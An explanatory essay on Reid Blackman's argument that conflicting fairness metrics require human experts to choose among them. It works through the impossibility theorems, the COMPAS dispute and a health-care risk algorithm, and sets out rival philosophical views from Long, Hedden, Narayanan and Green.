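# Reid Blackman on algorithmic bias and the limits of fairness metrics

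## What fairness metrics measure and why they conflict

Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises companies on AI ethics, wrote *Ethical Machines* (2022) and *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge* (2026). One of his subjects is algorithmic bias, which occurs when software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail treats some groups of people worse than others. Computer scientists try to detect this bias with fairness metrics, formulas that compare how a system treats different groups, for example by comparing its error rates for each group. Blackman holds that these metrics conflict and that mathematics cannot determine which of them, if any, fits a given use, so people with ethical, legal and business expertise must choose. In *Giving AI a moral compass*, an interview with the software company SAP, he said of AI's ethical risks in general, "Data scientists can't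 math their way out of these problems." The conflict between the metrics can be proved with little more than school arithmetic.

### Two kinds of error

Most of the systems in question take data about a person, such as income or past arrests, and produce a score that estimates how likely some outcome is, such as a loan applicant defaulting or a defendant committing another crime. Someone picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. A flagged applicant may be refused the loan, and a flagged defendant may be jailed before trial.

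Such a system can flag a person who would have repaid the loan, which is a false positive. It can also pass a person who goes on to default, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more defaulters but also flags more good borrowers. Because groups differ in size, statisticians compare rates rather than raw counts. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag.

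Both rates group people by what they went on to do, which nobody knows on the day of the decision. Precision is calculated only among the people the system flags, as the share who have the predicted outcome. A loan officer with a flagged file wants to know the precision, while a reliable borrower worried about an unjust refusal has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

Four common fairness requirements are based on these quantities. In the table, S is the score, t is the threshold, and Y is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for people who do not.

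| Requirement | What must be the same in each group | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged (or selected) | P(S > t) |
| Equalized odds | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | P(S > t, given Y = 0) and P(S ≤ t, given Y = 1) |
| Equal precision | The share of flagged people who have the outcome | P(Y = 1, given S > t) |
| Calibration | The actual frequency of the outcome at each score | P(Y = 1, given S = s), for every s |

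Demographic parity does not depend on whether the flags are right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring or admissions but hard to motivate for predicting crime. Her paper *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which supplies the central formula below, also points out that calibration does not guarantee equal precision, although the two look alike. Calibration concerns each score separately, while precision combines everyone who is flagged. If the flagged members of one group mostly score just above the threshold and those of another group mostly score far above it, a perfectly calibrated score will still give the two groups different precision.

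### A loan example

A hypothetical lending system screens two groups of 1,000 loan applicants each. If they all got loans, 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second would default. These default rates, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The system flags 80% of the future defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group would default.

| | First group | Second group |
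|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Good borrowers | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A good borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as a good borrower in the second, though nobody built this difference in. At 80% precision, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. The first group has more defaulters, so it gets more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and those wrong flags are spread over fewer good borrowers.

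If the system must now have a 10% false positive rate in both groups and still catch 80% of defaulters, it will meet equalized odds, but its flags will be less reliable in the second group than in the first. In the first group it wrongly flags 50 good borrowers, so 400 of its 450 flags are right and precision is 89%. In the second it wrongly flags 80, so 160 of 240 flags are right and precision is 67%. One in nine flagged applicants in the first group would have repaid, compared with one in three in the second. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to consider a flagged applicant's group before deciding.

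The change also does harm that the percentages don't show. In the second group, the bank denies loans to 40 more good borrowers without catching any more defaulters. The first group does benefit, but moving the threshold would not be enough to halve its false positives while still catching as many defaulters. That would take better information about the applicants. Without it, a bank could equalise the error rates only by accepting worse predictions for at least one group.

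The system fails demographic parity in both versions, flagging 50% and 20% of the two groups at first, then 45% and 24%. Even a lender who knew exactly who would default would fail it, flagging 500 people in one group and 200 in the other. To flag 350 in each, that lender would have to approve at least 150 known defaulters in the first group and refuse at least 150 known good borrowers in the second.

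### The general rule

The loan figures are an instance of a formula in Chouldechova's paper. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, Np have the outcome, and the system correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; at 80% precision that is 0.2/0.8, or one wrong flag for every four right. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not have the outcome gives the rate:

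FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the first group of applicants this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For the second it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is 1, so its false positive rate is zero in every group whatever the base rates. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, addresses this case by also requiring that the outcome be equally frequent among the people the system does not flag. Equal error rates are then impossible for groups with different base rates, unless prediction is perfect or the system flags everyone or no one.

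Chouldechova's formula concerns flags, while *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. The theorem covers three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, in the strict sense that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people who do not have it. These last two conditions generalise equal false negative and false positive rates. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

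Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not; by assumption, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p. That average is px + (1 − p)y, so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x), and since the right-hand side is the same for both groups, their base rates must be the same too. If x equals 1, y must be 0, so everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

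Neither exception helps much in practice. No one can predict defaults or crimes perfectly. When base rates are equal, one way to satisfy all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, but a lender could not use those scores to tell applicants apart. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. This limit applies whether people or computers produce the scores.

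Raghavan's *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024) reviews several attempts to get around these impossibility results. One design gives a human decision-maker calibrated scores, arranged so that applying a threshold to them produces equal error rates across groups. By Chouldechova's formula, precision must then differ between the groups. Other designs let the system pass some cases to a person. If the cases it keeps have equal base rates across groups, it can meet every fairness condition on those. But the person must still decide the rest, and the theorem applies to all the decisions together. Raghavan notes that the same limits apply to hiring, housing and financial services.

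### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and checked whether a new arrest followed within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

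| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge mainly on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

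Northpointe, the developer, now called Equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the scores predict about equally well for both races. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed roughly 5,000 of the same cases in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, and their results support the company on this point. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the rates were also close at the other scores. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the judges who use the product, and that things look very different to a defendant whom it wrongly marks as a future criminal.

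Both sides had the underlying facts right, as the philosopher Clinton Castro observes in *Just Machines*. They were citing different rows of the same table, and those rows are linked by the base rates in the top row. If both groups had the precision (61%) and false negative rate (37%) of ProPublica's whole sample and differed only in their base rates, Chouldechova's formula would give false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap is 16 percentage points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica measured.

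Chouldechova also tried the repair on the real data, reinterpreting the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. As in the loan example, equalizing the error rates widened the gap in precision.

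*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled the Broward data, which put the overall two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The base rates and precision in the table are therefore too high, though the error rates barely change. A deeper problem is that "reoffending" here means a new arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that police may arrest black people more often than white people who commit the same offence. If so, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing rather than conduct, and no metric computed from arrest records can separate the two.

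The articles and the proofs had little effect on the courts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in 2016 but still upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. At the end of that year, Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

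## Blackman's argument that people must choose the metric

The chapter on bias in *Ethical Machines*, whose opening appears in O'Reilly's *Bias*, begins with two defendants. One, rushing to collect a child from school, tried with a friend to steal a bike and a scooter worth a total of $80, and had a record of four juvenile misdemeanors. The other stole $86.35 worth of tools and had already spent five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Blackman asks the reader to imagine being the judge assessing their risk. Both cases match ones in ProPublica's report on COMPAS. The software scored the first defendant, a black teenager, at 8 and the second, a white man, at 3. Over the next two years, only the second faced new charges.

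Anyone can see that those two scores were wrong. It is harder to decide how a tool should spread its mistakes across thousands of defendants, and Blackman's argument concerns that decision. It has four steps:

1. There are many fairness metrics and they conflict, so a company cannot satisfy all of them.
2. Nothing in the mathematics shows which metric matters morally in a given use.
3. The reasons for choosing one must therefore come from outside the mathematics, from ethics, law and knowledge of the business.
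4. So people who have that knowledge must make the choice, one use at a time.

The book takes the conflict between fairness metrics as given. A later chapter, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Conclusions Executives Should Come To*, lists questions that a company faces every time it finds a use for AI, beginning with "Which of these incompatible metrics for bias are ethically appropriate?" The impossibility results establish that the metrics are incompatible, but they don't determine which are ethically appropriate. In MOSTLY AI's *AI ethics is science, not just philosophy*, a 2022 podcast interview with Alexandra Ebert, Blackman asked what would justify choosing one metric over another, and whether a company could pick any metric it liked and claim to have done its due diligence. He thinks it could not, because reducing bias involves "substantive and qualitative ethical and business decisions".

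In the SAP interview, Blackman said that quantitative techniques help to find and reduce risks but are not sufficient. He gave the example of software that scores employees' emails for aggression. Someone in human resources still has to read the flagged messages in context before deciding whether to act against anyone.

### "Which, if any"

Blackman separates the structure of an ethics programme from its content. "Structure concerns the way you identify and mitigate ethical risks," he writes in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Ethical Machines Quotes*, while content is what a company thinks those risks are. Structure includes committees and testing procedures. An example of content is the view that a bank wrongs reliable borrowers if it refuses them four times as often in one group as in another.

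In BRINK's *How to Implement AI Ethics in a Company*, Blackman said that many companies start building structure too early, when their content is still too general to put into practice. They declare, for instance, that they are for fairness. In Pondering AI's *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman* (2023), he remarked that the Ku Klux Klan would say the same, and that people start to disagree only when someone asks what fairness consists in. He recommends tying each value to things the company will always or never do. One of his examples is a promise never to release a model that nobody has vetted for bias. That promise still leaves the choice of metric open. As his questions to Ebert make clear, someone has to decide what the vetting involves and whether it uses metrics at all.

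Blackman draws a rule about structure from the conflict between fairness metrics, which is a problem of content. The rule, which he calls "Structure from Content Lesson #1", is that people with ethical, legal and business expertise must decide "which, if any" of the metrics suit a given use.

The words "if any" allow the experts to conclude that no formula on the list captures what might go wrong, rather than having to pick one. Blackman told BRINK that the main ethical risk of a self-driving car is killing and maiming pedestrians, and that facial recognition raises the problem of surveillance. A facial recognition system would still be a surveillance tool if its error rates were identical for every group.

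A system can also satisfy a metric and still treat people badly. A lender that refused one applicant in ten by lottery would flag 10% of each group, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 90% in both. It would meet demographic parity and equalized odds, yet it could not give any refused applicant a good reason. Blackman's list of questions for companies includes a separate question on whether the rules an AI has discovered are good, reasonable, just and fair. He also told Ebert that people are sometimes owed an explanation when a decision harms them.

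### What the business context contributes

The hypothetical lending system described earlier wrongly flagged 20% of the good borrowers in the first group and 5% in the second. Whether that is fair depends on what the bank does with a flag.

Suppose the bank refuses everyone the system flags. Reliable borrowers in the first group are then wrongly refused four times as often as those in the second. Now suppose the bank instead uses the scores to decide whom to offer free debt counselling. A wrong flag then leads to an unnecessary phone call to a reliable borrower. The people who could lose out are the future defaulters whom the system misses, and it misses the same share of them in both groups. The numbers are the same in both uses, but the gap in false positive rates is a serious objection to the first use and hardly matters in the second. A data scientist who had only the table could not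 tell which use the bank intended.

The cost of each mistake matters too. Suppose a default costs the bank $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost interest. A bank that counts only its own money should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 1 in 11, where the expected loss from lending equals the expected profit. If a wrongly refused borrower also loses $4,000, perhaps by taking a more expensive loan elsewhere, and the bank counts that loss too, the cutoff rises to 1 in 3. The bank's staff can estimate these sums, but whether to count the borrower's loss is an ethical question, and the answer changes how many people the bank refuses in both groups. Approval does not always benefit the applicant either, since a borrower who defaults may lose a home.

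The law may prevent a company from correcting an unfair outcome. Blackman described to SAP a bank that wants to distribute mortgages more fairly but can do so only by taking race, ethnicity or gender into account, which anti-discrimination law forbids. Making that adjustment raises the bank's risk of an investigation, but without it the bank may discriminate inadvertently and be investigated for that.

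### A choice made before any metric

Before anyone computes a metric, a company can go wrong by asking a system to predict the wrong thing. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to select patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used tool of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in 2019. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

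The researchers obtained the tool's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as black with 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. The researchers linked each score to the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims, so they could check it against illness and cost.

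At the cutoff for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to slides published by the National Academies. In the published paper, this correction raised the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

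The software had been predicting health care costs, which Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes as a common benchmark for medical need. But black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. In the hospital's data, black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

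Whether this tool passed a bias check depended on the outcome being checked. According to the National Academies slides, the scores were well calibrated by race for cost, meaning that black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The scores failed the same test when the researchers replaced cost with health. Calibration can be calculated for any outcome, so even a company that had settled on it as the one correct metric would still have had to decide whether its programme was about money or sickness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* places the error of choosing the wrong outcome, known as label bias, in the first stage of development, before there is a model to measure. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer said, "The way we teach algorithms is an instantiation of our values."

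Obermeyer and colleagues had to choose metrics themselves. One of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, had co-written the impossibility proof with Kleinberg and Raghavan, and their paper acknowledges that not all the conditions can hold together. They therefore chose metrics "most relevant to the real-world use of the algorithm". The tool was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, so they asked whether patients with equal scores were equally healthy. Blackman also recommends starting from a system's purpose and then choosing the metric.

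In the SAP interview, Blackman mentions that regulators investigated Optum, which news reports had identified as the tool's maker. He offers this as an example of the ethical, reputational and legal risks that AI brings to a business. He came closer to the study's lesson in his conversation with Ebert. She recalled an AI manager at a large company who told her that its models worked badly for black people, that better data would cost too much, and that the company was happy if they worked for white people. Blackman called that goal disgusting but pointed out that the model had met its specifications. "They should have had different specifications," he said. getAbstract's review of *Ethical Machines* lists reconsidering the AI's goal among his remedies for bias.

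The study also shows how useful mathematics can be once someone has asked the right question. Ordinary statistics were enough to detect and measure the bias when health replaced cost as the metric.

### Judgment or preference

Asking experts to choose a metric would have little point if ethics were a matter of taste, and Blackman says many executives see it that way, as "squishy" and subjective. He thinks their reasons are bad. The usual one is that people disagree about right and wrong, so there is no truth about it. But people also disagree about evolution and the shape of the Earth, he told MOSTLY AI, and nobody concludes that the Earth has no shape. Others object that science cannot verify ethical claims. He responds by asking them to scientifically verify the principle that one should believe only what science can verify.

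In the Pondering AI interview, Blackman compared ethical deliberation to a jury deciding whether the butler did it. Jurors can reasonably come down on either side of a close case, though one side must be mistaken. His book calls such mistaken positions "wrong but reasonably held". A careful group of experts could therefore choose the wrong fairness metric. Blackman accepts that risk and asks companies for due diligence, meaning a serious effort to avoid what a reasonable person would consider wrong.

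His replies refute two arguments for subjectivism but don't prove that ethics is objective, and he concedes that there may be better arguments for subjectivism. But the case for expert choice doesn't require objective moral truth. It requires only that some reasons for choosing a metric are better than others, and the counselling example suggests that they are. Someone who insisted on equal false positive rates there, even though this meant missing more people who needed help, would have misunderstood who could be hurt.

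### From conflict to choice

The metrics can conflict even if one of them is correct. "The butler did it" and "the butler didn't do it" conflict, and one of them is true. Equalized odds, for example, could be the correct measure of fairness everywhere, and the other metrics could be wrong. Blackman can hardly dismiss this possibility, given what he says about disagreement and truth. He therefore needs a separate defence of the second step of his argument, that the mathematics does not show which metric matters morally.

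Taken literally, that step is correct. The proof of an impossibility theorem would be just as valid if one of its conditions were morally worthless. To conclude from the theorem that people should use calibration, someone has to add a premise about how people ought to treat one another, which mathematics can't supply. But a philosopher might supply that premise once, for every use, and companies could then look up the answer. Blackman's conclusion that experts must choose afresh for each use therefore also requires that the right metric vary from one use to another.

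Some of Blackman's remarks support this argument only weakly. He told Pondering AI that letting one value, such as privacy, override all others in every circumstance is a kind of fanaticism. By the same reasoning, a bank should not always put equalising its error rates above everything else. But that shows only that fairness sometimes has to give way to other values. Equalized odds could still be the correct measure of fairness, even if a bank had good reason to fall short of it.

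His comparison with medicine has a similar weakness. Ebert suggested that an official body could issue guidance on which metrics to use in, for example, credit scoring. Blackman said this sounded great but he was sceptical. He pointed out that medical research has regulations, yet review boards still examine each proposed experiment because the risks differ from case to case. Since one industry needs these reviews, he doubted that AI, which spans every industry, could do without them. This is a good argument for looking at individual cases. But review boards apply common standards, such as informed consent, to very different experiments, and company committees might likewise apply one official metric to very different systems.

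His remark to Ebert about regulation is a better defence: "Discriminatory impacts are a subset of differential impacts." Fairness metrics detect differences between groups, but whether a difference is discriminatory, he said, varies by industry and use. A clinic that invites more women than men to breast cancer screening and an employer that invites more men than women to interviews both fail demographic parity, yet nobody objects to the clinic's choice, while the employer may well be discriminating. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. The bank's two uses of its scores illustrate the same point about error rates.

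A critic could reply that one principle explains all these verdicts, such as that no group should be more exposed than another to harmful mistakes. The right metric would then vary between cases only because the facts vary. Blackman, who thinks ethical questions have right answers, could accept that. But someone would still have to find out which mistakes hurt whom, and how badly, and that information is not in the scores.

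## Two rival views: one metric is right, or fairness lies elsewhere

Some philosophers think argument can settle much of the conflict between fairness metrics for all uses. If they are right, Blackman's experts have fewer choices to make. Other critics, several of whom have built or studied these systems, think the metrics are the wrong place to look for fairness. On their view, the experts could choose the best metric and still miss most of the harm.

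### Long's case against equal false positive rates

ProPublica's charge against COMPAS rested on unequal error rates. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and that the same reasoning applies to false negative rates.

He starts with thresholds. Anyone who acts on a score needs a level of risk above which acting is better than holding back, and that level depends on the value of the four possible results. Let TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the values of a true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. In the simplest model, which only weighs expected gains and losses, the threshold is:

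p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

For a bank that loses $10,000 on a default and $1,000 by turning away a good borrower, this gives a cutoff of 1,000/11,000, or 1 in 11, as before. Long thinks ethics involves more than expected value, since jailing someone needlessly may violate a right as well as cause harm. But a threshold still has to reflect how bad each mistake is, and he thinks fairness depends on setting it correctly.

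This is also why he thinks fairness requires calibration. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and judges who are unaware of the difference jail everyone who scores 8 or more. A white defendant with an 8 then has a 20% chance of being jailed needlessly, and a black defendant has a 40% chance. In effect, the judges apply a lower risk threshold to black defendants, as if jailing them by mistake mattered less.

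He argues that unequal false positive rates are different, using the example of a teacher grading papers from two discussion sections. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the B grades the teacher gives are correct.

| | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
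| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Filbert, a student in the second section, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in the first. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the first section, because the same teacher would have applied the same rubric there. Suppose the teacher had graded the first section more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them by mistake. Filbert should then be glad he was not in that section, even though its false positive rate would still be only 15%.

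Long generalises from Filbert, arguing that a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer belonging to the other group. People without such a reason have no complaint that the procedure treats their group unfairly, and if nobody has a complaint, there is no unfairness.

Long also objects that when scores are calibrated and base rates differ, a decision-maker can equalise false positive rates only by using a different threshold for each group. If a programme gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher bar for black defendants, so some would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk got the money. He thinks the metric looked attractive in the COMPAS dispute because the group with the higher base rate was also the disadvantaged one.

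The grading example is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the false positive rates differ. If every A paper had the same chance of getting a B, the rates in the two sections would be equal, so the A papers in the second section must have looked weaker to the teacher than those in the first. In a classroom this could be luck. In lending, reliable borrowers in one group might look risky because many of them pay rent in cash, which doesn't show up in a credit file. Belonging to another group would not help them if their files stayed the same, so under Long's test they have no complaint. But they do have a complaint about the information the bank relies on, and the gap in false positive rates is a sign of it.

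Long denies only that a gap in rates is itself unfair. He accepts that the gap can be evidence of miscalibration or of deeper inequality, and that a high rate can damage a whole community, which may justify a higher threshold there.

### Coins and rooms

Brian Hedden, a philosopher now at MIT, goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He examines eleven criteria and looks for a plainly fair predictor, because any criterion that such a predictor violates can't be a requirement of fairness.

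In Hedden's thought experiment, each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor reads each label, uses the number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden assumes that the coins land in exactly the expected proportions.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
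| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do better. Yet it fails demographic parity, equalized odds, equal precision and every other criterion on Hedden's list except calibration. The impossibility results can't explain this, because the base rates are equal. The predictor fails these criteria because room A has clearer cases, while every coin in room B has close to even odds.

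One fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it, but Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" required, and he doubts that it is sufficient. He also points out that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and therefore the data about them. And he is judging predictions, which people can still use unjustly. In his comparison, a city worried about how congestion charges affect poorer drivers could keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate predictor and change its bail thresholds or its social policy.

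Even calibration can conflict with other principles, such as the rule against using group membership. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins, about which people know only that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room, so he would give up the rule. A company that did the same with race could face a claim of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait.

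Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) answered Hedden in *People are not coins*. They accept that his argument is valid, as Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary, but deny that it applies to most machine learning. A borrower can't be tested repeatedly, the way a coin can be tossed a thousand times to learn its bias, so a model has to rely on data about other people who resemble her. They allow that such predictions may be justified, for example when they prevent greater harm, but say that the predictions must then be fair, which may require some of the criteria Hedden rejected.

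Hedden partly anticipated this. He also considers ordinary behaviour such as defaulting on a loan, again with people assigned to rooms at random, and reaches the same result. But he assumes that each person's score equals their own probability of default. A model trained on other people's data can be right on average about everyone with a certain record and wrong about many of them individually. The reply therefore weakens the inference from the coin example to lending, but it does not show that fairness requires any of the ten criteria. Hertweck treats that question as open.

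Calibration also has critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in ordinary hiring nobody thinks a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that algorithms should be no different. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose work Raghavan summarises, objects that calibration concerns what to believe, whereas fairness concerns what to do.

### What is left to choose

Blackman could reply that Long and Hedden are doing what he asks for, since neither derives a verdict from the theorems by mathematics. This reply is a reconstruction from his general argument. Long's premise that people have no complaint unless they have reason to prefer another group's position is a moral claim, and Hedden relies on his readers to judge that the coin predictor is fair.

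That does not show that experts must choose a metric anew for each use. If Long is right, a company can permanently drop equal false positive rates from its requirements, and a committee would waste its time reconsidering them for every product. Blackman would have to find a flaw in Long's argument or accept that experts have fewer metrics to choose from.

The committee would still have plenty to decide. Long's thresholds depend on how bad each mistake is, and a needless refusal of credit is worse than a needless offer of debt counselling. It would also have to decide what the scores should be calibrated to. The health care software that Obermeyer's team studied was calibrated for cost but not for illness. Long raises the same problem with COMPAS, whose scores track rearrest rather than crime. Hedden concludes that good design depends on ethical considerations and on facts "not reducible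 to a simple formula".

### Fairness as a category error

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, but his *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) rejects the terms of this debate. People who ask whether an algorithm is fair may be asking about its statistics, which he thinks are only loosely connected to what happens to anyone. Or they may be asking about the whole decision process, including the institution and the people in it, which nobody can assess by looking at the algorithm alone.

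He asks what would have followed if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they might commit, and the old dispute about whether a state may do that would still have been unresolved.

The effects of a risk score can depend heavily on the people who use it. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Megan Stevenson's research, which Narayanan cites, traced the difference to the judges, which an audit of the tool's error rates would not have found. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, while within any one county the two groups saw similar increases in release.

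Narayanan thinks a decade of campaigning and research on algorithmic fairness has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. He credits it with some successes. Facebook changed its ad targeting, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police altered a tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He says that public scrutiny and the threat of legal action prompted these changes, but that few other cases had such a simple remedy.

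Hiring software is Narayanan's main example of failure. Vendors advertise that their products passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Journalists in Germany tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, and found that digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video sharply raised the scores. A tool like that could treat every group alike and still be useless. Employers mostly use such tools to fill lower-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so poorer applicants bear the indignity of performing for a machine. Metrics computed within a single system can't capture that pattern. Narayanan calls the push to make hiring software fair a bandage for a bandage, because the software itself covers up the fact that companies don't know how to hire well.

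In other cases the missing protection is a right of appeal, which equal error rates do not provide. Dutch authorities, for example, used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal forced the cabinet to resign in 2021.

Sometimes the obstacle is political. In 2016 reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. The gap is easy to compute, but people disagree about how far a retailer must make up for the country's history of segregation. Narayanan thinks scholars cannot settle this disagreement by picking a definition of fairness, and that it should be left to democratic politics.

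He judges the movement by selected cases rather than by a count of harms prevented, and he concedes that it is hard to test whether small fixes delay deeper reform. His argument also leaves room for measurement, since checking whether interview scores predict job performance is a statistical exercise. He praises a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. Long's threshold formula requires values like these.

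### Judging what a system does

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, reached a similar position by building a system that failed. His book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) proposes that data scientists judge algorithms by their effects in the world. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix 2026), an interview about the book, he describes a summer project in which his team built a model for the city of Memphis to predict which properties needed investment. The website stopped working soon after the team handed it over because the city lacked the staff to maintain it, and there was no money for the repairs and demolitions anyway.

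The Memphis case shows that a sound model can be useless, which is a different problem from being unfair. Green's later research is closer to Blackman's subject. He found that tools can satisfy metrics for both accuracy and fairness and still fail because their intended users misread the information or don't want it.

In earlier work, which Raghavan reviews, Green proposed starting from the inequality. Reformers would first identify what is unjust, then work out what might remedy it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. Green thinks this approach avoids the impossibility results, because metrics with no moral importance of their own can conflict without creating a dilemma. The theorems would still apply to any predictions the reformers made, as Raghavan points out, but a wrong prediction matters less when it leads to extra support than when it leads to jail.

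### The same mistake at every firm

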